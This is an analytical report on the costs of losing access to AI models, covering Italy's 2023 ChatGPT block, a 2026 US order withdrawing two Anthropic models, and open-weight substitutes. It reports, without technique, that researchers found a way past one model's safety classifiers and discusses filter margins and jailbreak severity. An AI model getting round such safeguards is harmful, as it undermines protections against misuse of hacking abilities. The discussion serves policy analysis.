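The most dramatic figure from the Italian block comes from a working paper on stock returns by Bertomeu and colleagues, who matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones from other EU countries and Britain. They classed companies as "exposed" if they were in information or professional services, where ChatGPT could help with many tasks. They left out finance because European banks were in turmoil that spring. The exposed Italian companies' returns were 8.7% lower than the comparison would suggest.

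The 8.7% figure combines two gaps. Over the four weeks, exposed companies' shares did 4.7% better than other shares elsewhere in Europe, but about 4% worse than other shares in Italy. More than half of the 8.7% therefore reflects gains abroad that exposed Italian companies did not share, and the rest reflects their falling behind other Italian companies.

Even 4% is far too large a loss for four weeks without a chatbot. A company worth ten years of its profits would lose less than 1% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years. Bertomeu and colleagues consider this possible because the shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If they are right, the 8.7% reflects fear of a long ban more than harm from the four-week block. Alternatively, something else may have held back a few large Italian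 companies, which count for more because the analysis weights companies by market value. The researchers also checked whether exposed companies react more strongly to any bad news about Italy, and found no such gap after the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country's debt in August 2022.

The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly. Relative to the matched companies abroad, smaller companies did about 7% worse than large ones, and younger companies did about 7% worse than old ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that the block protected established companies from newer rivals, which can use a cheap chatbot in place of staff they cannot afford. The result also fits the expectation that small firms have fewer ways around a ban.

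The journal version has a new title and a narrower subject. Its abstract reports results on analysts, reactions to earnings announcements and the gap between buying and selling prices, but does not mention the returns of exposed companies. The 8.7% figure is safer to cite as a working-paper result than as an established cost of the block.

### From a chatbot to agents

According to the Garante, the free version of ChatGPT that Italians lost ran on GPT-3.5 and the paid version on GPT-4. A programmer typed in a question, copied the answer out and checked whether it worked. A company that has handed whole tasks to an agent, a model that works largely on its own, would need people to do those tasks if it lost access, and it may no longer employ them. ChatGPT had been public for only four months by March 2023, so hardly any Italian company could have reorganised itself around it, and the Italian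 estimates include almost none of this kind of harm. They are probably much too low for a ban that removed all agents.

Most bans on a frontier model would not go that far, however. Italians lost the only widely available general-purpose chatbot and had little to replace it with, apart from Copilot for code. If a country banned one company's newest model in 2026, people would lose only the difference in capability between that model and the best one still available, which the Italian studies did not measure. That loss could be smaller than in 2023, even though agents are worth far more than GPT-3.5 was.

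The possible benefit to beginners is even less likely to carry over. If ChatGPT held them back because half of its programming answers were wrong, a more accurate model should hold them back less. The Korean diary study's concern that people learn less when a model does the work would remain, but a four-week block is too short to test it properly, because a student who learned more during those weeks would probably not have shown it on GitHub by May.

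Researchers could not simply repeat the GitHub studies after a new ban, either. In 2023 it was reasonable to assume that a person had made each saved change. AI agents can now write and save changes themselves, often many more than a person would. If a ban took the agents away, the number of saved changes could fall sharply even where people still finished the same projects on time. A new study would have to look at whether the software worked and when customers got it.

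## What happened when the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed an outbound ban on two of Anthropic's hosted models, barring foreigners from using them. For a little over 18 days the public, Americans included, could use neither model. People who lost Fable 5 could switch to a slightly weaker model the same evening, whereas the Italians who lost ChatGPT in 2023 had little to replace it with. The 2026 ban is therefore closer to a test of how much a capability gap matters. One study looked for an effect on programmers' work and found none it could distinguish from chance.

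### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government raised no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

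Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Around the end of May, officials also threatened Anthropic with export controls because a foreign telecoms company that they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had received a Mythos model. Anthropic withdrew that company's access, but a source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that it did so without any such threat.

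On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive then raised the matter on a White House call about another subject. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, then gave it 90 minutes to take both down, according to an Anthropic source. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off every customer.

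Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Axios, Anthropic was already refusing customers in hostile countries. Lutnick gave no reason to worry about other users the order covered, such as a hospital in Canada or a French engineer in California.

Talks continued almost daily. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick cleared more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. The clearance also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone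 for a few more days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, in which the bypass was narrow and uncovered only minor software flaws.

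Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. The evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the bypass produced, although most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

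The government's worry rested only partly on those flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. A harmless bypass of the safeguards could mean that a harmful one is close, and Amazon's report convinced officials that one was, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

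Anthropic responds that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin around the dangerous ones. If this margin works as intended, someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the margin, which reveals little about how hard it would be to reach the dangerous abilities. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their reported agreement complicates the government's case, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

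The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists the telecoms company and the quarrel with the Pentagon as rival explanations, and doubts that anyone will ever know which was decisive. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth celebrated the order online (Fortune, 2026), which gave people reason to doubt that it was purely technical.

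### The price of getting the models back

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8, the model users had during the outage, answers those requests instead.

Anthropic did not publish the number of extra false alarms, but the safeguards were already lowering Fable 5's performance before the change. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult computing tasks, safety refusals switched roughly a fifth of Fable 5's runs to the older model, Opus 4.8. This was the main reason Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points on that test. The share of runs switched is presumably lower in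 everyday work.

Even a small increase in false alarms adds up, because the new filter has no end date. The outage lasted about 5% of a year, so if the filter wrongly diverted an extra 5% of requests for a year, users would lose about as much use of Fable 5 as they lost in June. The actual loss may be well below that, because Anthropic has promised to reduce the false alarms.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

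- It will give designated agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
- It will notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so some of this was not new. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what available tools already allow, which Anthropic and the government had disagreed about in June.

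Anthropic's acceptance of the stricter filter is poor evidence that the old one was inadequate. The company was preparing to list its shares, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. From 26 June, only government-approved customers could use the model. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) describes how OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI opened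 the model to the public on 9 July, after further testing by CAISI.

A White House official disputed that the government had approved anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). The president's order of 2 June does rule out mandatory licensing, but OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the norm.

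| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Selected partners | Not released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Over 100 US organisations | Approved customers |
| 1–8 July | General public | Selected organisations | Approved customers |
| From 9 July | General public | Selected organisations | General public |

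The delay probably did less harm than the withdrawal of Fable 5, since nobody had started to rely on GPT-5.6. But it held back more than dangerous abilities. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the middle one as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Most customers therefore waited 13 days for a price cut on abilities they already had. Comparing the best model with the best permitted one would leave out this loss.

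A source told Axios that officials had intervened because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This suggests that the government was not simply punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order.

### Did programmers get less done?

Hua treated the outage as a natural experiment. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to a pull request (a proposed change to a project on GitHub) naming the model it used. Hua found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and did not appear to have used Fable 5. During the outage, the share of the first group's labelled pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%. Most of the rest named Opus 4.8.

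Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the true effect may be zero. The developers did not slow down during the outage. They opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the launch and 5.2 after the outage.

The study's title claims more than these numbers can support. Developers merged more than 90% of the pull requests with or without Fable 5, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged their own pull requests 95% of the time, so a merge means that the developer considered the work finished, whatever its quality. The study also did not measure time, so a developer who needed an extra hour with Opus 4.8 to finish the same change would count as unaffected.

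The main estimate also covers only a small part of these developers' work, since about 7% of their pull requests during the outage carried a Claude label. Hua left out the first weekend because code proposed then might have been written before the switch. That was sensible for comparing two models, but it excludes the days when the interruption itself would have done the most damage.

A second analysis in the same paper avoids some of these problems by following developers through ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next. Across five upgrades and 1,208 switches by developers, the merge rate fell by 0.9 points, which is again indistinguishable from zero. Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with a margin of error from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. The data are therefore still compatible with a worthwhile gain, including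 one as large as the 8% a year that Merali measured in working time.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI the tasks that the older model can already do. This agrees with the reviewers who found the newest models worth their price only on long or difficult jobs. The outage probably did not greatly reduce how much code developers finished, but a smaller reduction, concentrated in the hardest work, could easily have gone unnoticed. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on other professionals, such as lawyers or scientists.

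### Foreign staff at American laboratories

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to models that some of them had helped build. Rozenshtein notes that under export law this would affect staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Those staff could include researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards, in which case the order hindered the repair the government wanted.

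The exemption of 26 June solved most of the problem after two weeks. Mayer Brown points out that it applied only to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so staff who had regained access to Mythos 5 were probably missing little. Anthropic finished the new classifier by 30 June, so the order may have slowed the repair but did not stop it.

There is no visible gap in Anthropic's releases either. Hua lists the launch of Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July. This is weak evidence that research was unharmed, because Anthropic had presumably done much of the work on both models before 12 June, and the effects of losing two weeks of research would appear later, if at all. The effect on recruitment could last longer. A foreign engineer choosing between laboratories in San Francisco and London now knows that a letter from the US government can end access to the San Francisco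 laboratory's best models overnight. Rozenshtein expects lasting controls of this kind to make it very difficult for American companies to attract foreign talent, but no hiring figures since June are available to test this.

### Security staff

On Sunday 14 June, security professionals led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos asked the government in an open letter to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories that evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. There were 126 by the time SC Media reported on the letter. The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders while attackers could use others, such as Chinese open-weight models that were only months behind.

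They also argued that the bypass had exposed nothing that GPT-5.5 or Kimi could not do. These arguments are in tension, because defenders could have switched to other models if those were just as good at finding flaws. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier described as a threat. The signatories could reply that Fable 5 may be no better than other models at the task in Amazon's report but still be better at the rest of a defender's job.

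How much defenders lost depends on which model they had. Fable 5's filters blocked so much security work that, according to the letter, they became a joke among security professionals on launch day. Stamos himself said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and ask for all its security bugs. The Mythos models are far more capable, but only about 200 organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, and they had used Mythos 5 for three days at most. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, so these organisations presumably kept the earlier Mythos Preview.

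The letter is a good record of what experienced people feared, but it does not contain a count of flaws that went unfixed, and nobody seems to have published one since.

### Companies' sales

Investors worried more about the precedent than about the weeks without access. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quotes a note by Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who wrote that "you can't rely on something that could be switched off". A business that shares this view might spread its spending over several providers or avoid long contracts. Anthropic probably lost little revenue directly, because it had planned to include Fable 5 in paid subscriptions at no extra charge for the first two weeks. Axios suggests that the ban may even have saved the company money on an expensive model.

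After the government lifted the ban, the forecaster FutureSearch's median forecast of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead stayed near $1.1 trillion, while its pessimistic forecast recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they fit the view that the order mainly raised the risk of a very bad outcome.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), the actual results in Anthropic's filing for its stock listing in October showed rapidly growing sales, and the filing listed the company's conflict with the administration among the risks. Growth did slow in the third quarter, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Sales lost during the outage can't explain that slowdown, because the outage fell almost entirely in the second quarter, which ended on 30 June. The order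 might still have slowed growth by making customers nervous, but the cause might also have been competition from GPT-5.6, which went on general sale in the second week of July.

### Why a lasting ban could be different

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the United States cut it off, so companies had even less time to come to depend on it than Italian firms had with ChatGPT. Anthropic had released the substitute, Opus 4.8, on 28 May, less than two weeks before Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software problems, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and Fable 5 scored 80.0%.

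Users could also expect the model to return. On the first evening, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible, so people with a difficult job could put it off until July. Under a lasting ban, they would have to do the job with a weaker model, pay someone to do it, or find a way around the ban.

Almost everyone also lost Fable 5 at the same time, so an American software firm did not fall behind a German one. If the order had stayed in force, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to build a way to check nationality, and Americans would then have regained access while foreigners went without. The June outage therefore provides almost no evidence about the harm of falling behind competitors, which could be the larger part of the harm for people in the countries shut out.

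The harm from a longer ban would also have depended on whether it covered one product or a level of ability. An order against Fable 5 alone would soon have mattered little to most programmers, because Opus 5 scored 79.2% on the same test when it came out on 24 July. If the government had instead barred every model better than Opus 4.8, programmers would have been left with a model nearly 21 points behind Opus 5.5, which scored 89.9% on 22 September, though Hua's results suggest that such points can't be converted directly into lost work. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. A lasting ban based on that threshold would have covered more models as they reached it.

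## Can a country replace the models its people cannot use?

A country that had permanently lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could have replaced it by November. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with enough computing power can run it, whatever the US government decides. It scores higher than Fable 5 on an index that combines many tests. But Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 by 4 November, and was selling Fable 5.2 by December. A country shut out of all the leading American models would find a replacement for each one, but would stay some months behind for as long as the ban lasted.

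### How far behind the substitutes are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) with 368 points, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so the best open-weight model was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months behind. A government that trusts neither hosted American models nor Chinese weights would therefore fall another three months behind.

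Other researchers have measured the gap with other tests. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran two Chinese models on its own servers and published one set of results in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on 17 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), places Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on two indexes, with very different results.

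| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight and best closed model, 3 December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | The same, average for January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US model, average from 2023 to late 2025 | 7 (between 4 and 14) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models, July 2026, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | The same, with an estimated score on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
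| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, June 2026 | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and US models, 2026 | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Merali estimated that each year of progress cut the time for a professional task by 8%. If that rate still holds, a worker with a model three months old needs about 2% longer than one with the newest model, or half a minute more on a 25-minute task. At ten months the difference is about 7%, so even the larger estimates imply a modest loss for ordinary work.

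### How researchers calculate a lag

For most of these figures, researchers look back from the trailing model's score to when the leading models first reached it, and count the months since. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By scaling01's estimate, its ability lay between those of two OpenAI models released on 5 February and 5 March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

The lag also grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, although both it and the frontier model it matched were unchanged. Comparing one model's lag on its release day with another's several weeks after release can make the older model look worse than it is.

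The index matters too. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability and on two properties of the benchmark:

*Expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)*

Difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and slope is how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, if the slope were 0.1, a model with capability 8 points above the difficulty would score 69%. Epoch AI fits all the benchmarks together, so it can compare models that have not taken the same tests. Artificial Analysis instead chooses the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index and their weights by hand. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of that index in July, and Kimi K3 is good at both. This helps explain why Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index but about five months behind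 on Epoch AI's.

The method behind Epoch AI's figure of four months favors open-weight models. Its researchers recalculated the index many times with resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in the same period was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at the 14 points a year Epoch AI found for the frontier. The gap may have narrowed since. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put it at 5 points on 1 September, or a little over four months at the same rate.

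Percentages are harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. A gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index is also small as a percentage, at about 5% of the leaders' scores in May, but OpenAI needed eight and a half months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of it is a poor guide to how long a country would have to wait.

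For people under a ban, the forward-looking gap, the time until a substitute reaches today's best model, is more useful than the backward-looking lag, and it can be much longer. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was well ahead of every earlier model, but its release did not change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 was still at the level of models from February and March. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and its rival Z.ai would reach Mythos Preview's level in late December, between eight and nine months after its release.

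On a composite of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, open-weight models took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o after about seven months. On Raschka's index, open-weight models matched Fable 5 in under five months. These waits come from different tests, and three models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a ban on a single model now loses its effect sooner than it would have in 2023.

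### What the benchmarks miss

Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen. Z.ai ranked its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI tested that ranking with PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public coding test) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
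| PortBench (private coding test) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (public science test) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public coding test and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Z.ai may have trained its model with the public tests in mind, or PortBench may be harder and so separate strong models better. CAISI is a US government body and might prefer to find Chinese models weaker, but the independent LessWrong post found the same difference between public and private tests.

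An average also doesn't show which people could switch. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). It was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In July, Kimi K3 could therefore have fully replaced Fable 5 for a web designer who lost access to it, but not for a mathematician.

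The gap between closed and open-weight models is wider on long tasks than on short ones. Mozilla used data from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures task length by how long a human would take, and estimated that closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. Both kinds could do tasks of under eight hours, but only closed models could do those of eight to twelve hours. Open-weight models reached that level about four months later. Companies that rely on models for day-long tasks would therefore notice a ban well before people who use them for help with an email.

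Substitutes are usually cheaper, which makes up for some of the loss. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. List prices can be misleading, however, because some models write much more to reach an answer. Providers bill output by the token, a short piece of text. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model produced 150 million tokens during testing, compared with a median of 87 million.

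Another common objection to these estimates matters less for the harm a ban does to ordinary users, which depends on the gap between models people can actually get. Epoch AI points out that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, so the true gap between what American and Chinese developers can build may be larger, but unreleased models help almost nobody outside the laboratories.

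### China's years without American chatbots

China's experience shows that a country can build substitutes, but that it can take a long time. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but Baidu did not open its Ernie chatbot to the general public until the end of August 2023. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model of 2023 scored about 117, while GPT-4, released that March, scored 126. A Chinese model first overtook GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. By the end of 2025 the leading Chinese models scored about 145 and the leading American ones a little over 150.

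People in China who obeyed the rules therefore went without any comparable chatbot for most of a year, then used one that was up to 14 months behind. Merali estimates that a 14-month lag adds about 10% to the time a task takes, and that the average lag of seven months adds about 5%. Having no domestic chatbot in the early months probably did more harm than having an outdated one later, although few people anywhere relied on chatbots yet.

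The counterargument to these losses is that exclusion sheltered Chinese laboratories from foreign competition. Economists call this the infant-industry argument. New firms often start out worse than established foreign ones, and they may never earn the money or gain the experience to improve if customers can choose the foreign product. With ChatGPT out of reach, Chinese users had to try Baidu, Alibaba and their rivals. China now has many developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese laboratories against three leading American ones. Competition among so many laboratories would also reduce a common problem with protection, that sheltered firms stop trying.

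France, which had no such shelter, offers a rough comparison. Its leading laboratory, Mistral, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. The model scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while Alibaba's best open-weight model, released the week before, scored about 139. The margins of error overlap, and the difference could easily come from money or computing power.

Chinese developers could still use OpenAI's API until July 2024, which probably also helped. They could study the best foreign products, and perhaps train on their outputs, without having to compete with them at home. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models, and scaling01 thinks at least some of their progress came from this, although nobody outside the laboratories knows how much. A ban that had kept out Chinese engineers as well as consumers might have slowed the domestic industry.

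Protection at home also cannot explain Chinese success abroad, where Chinese models compete directly with American ones. Many Chinese models are free to download. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, links this strategy to China's wider industrial dominance. Protection seems more likely to have given Chinese companies customers than better models, and it did not put them in the lead. Through 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index was American. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that China's lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and tries to stop distillation.

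Few countries could copy China, which had more than a billion potential users, many trained researchers and several technology companies rich enough to lose money for years. If a country of ten million people banned foreign models to make room for its own, its laboratories would have a much smaller market to recover training costs from.

Comparing rates of AI use in blocked and unblocked countries is a poor way to measure the harm of exclusion, because the countries differ in other ways that affect use. Several of the blocked countries are poor and would probably use less AI even with full access. A model that works well in English may also be much less useful in a language with little text online. Usage figures from American providers leave out people who use a domestic chatbot and count VPN users in the wrong country. The Italian studies avoid most of these problems.

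### Late launches in the European Union

The EU has not banned the leading chatbots, but companies have launched several AI products there months after their first release elsewhere.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
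| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

Local rules account for at least some of these delays. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information, and Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. But the companies had their own reasons to blame regulation, and a firm short of computing power or translators might launch first in its home market anyway.

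Apart from Italians during a four-week block, Europeans could use ChatGPT while they waited for Bard, so many of them probably lost nothing from the delay. Meta AI and Apple Intelligence were mainly convenient additions to products people already had, so an 18-month delay to one of them could easily do less harm than a month without the best model for programming. No study appears to have measured the harm from these delays.

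When a model's weights are public, delaying its launch in one region limits only who has permission to use it. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 families gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. The files were still on the internet, so a student in Frankfurt could have found a copy in minutes, although a careful bank there would have gone without the models.

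### Alternatives after the June order

On 16 June 2026, four days after the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and rated it about level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. It was a poor replacement for Fable 5. Foreigners could still use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, and these beat GLM-5.2 on most of CAISI's tests.

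A foreign company that switched to GLM-5.2 that month thus gave up some quality for protection against another order. Whether that was sensible depends on how likely such an order is and how much harm an interruption would do. A hospital that relies on AI to sort urgent referrals cannot wait three weeks for its model to come back, as a newspaper that uses one to suggest headlines could. Both could also keep the American model for daily work and have an open-weight one ready in case they lose access, which would be a smaller sacrifice than giving up the better model altogether.

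Running a leading open-weight model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and processing requests takes additional memory. A university or a mid-sized bank could afford that for its own staff, but a government serving millions of citizens would need many times more hardware. Individuals can run smaller models at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release.

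Training a model from scratch gives a country more control, but it costs more and usually produces a weaker model. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, released the weights, the training data and the code. Almost no other developer publishes all three. Outsiders can check what went into the Swiss model, and no foreign government can withdraw it. But American and Chinese companies made all the leading models in Epoch AI's 2026 comparison, and scaling01 sees no meaningful interest in Europe in competing at that level.

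National and local projects make more sense for needs that big companies have no commercial reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The Māori lacked a good speech model even without a ban by any American company. A small local model can meet that kind of need better than a frontier model, but it will not replace Fable 5 for a software firm in Auckland.

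Many governments will find it cheapest to adapt a foreign developer's model weights to their own language and laws. They can keep the weights they have downloaded, but they depend on the developer for the next version. Under China's October draft, a country that switches from American to Chinese models may need the Chinese government's permission instead of the American government's.

### Security teams without Mythos

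A lag of a few months is harder to bear where someone is trying to exploit it, as in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities from a model without safeguards. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability it had seen. A bank that cannot use such a model gets little of this preparation time, but it will face the same attackers once they have similar abilities.

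Open models lag closed ones by a short time. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

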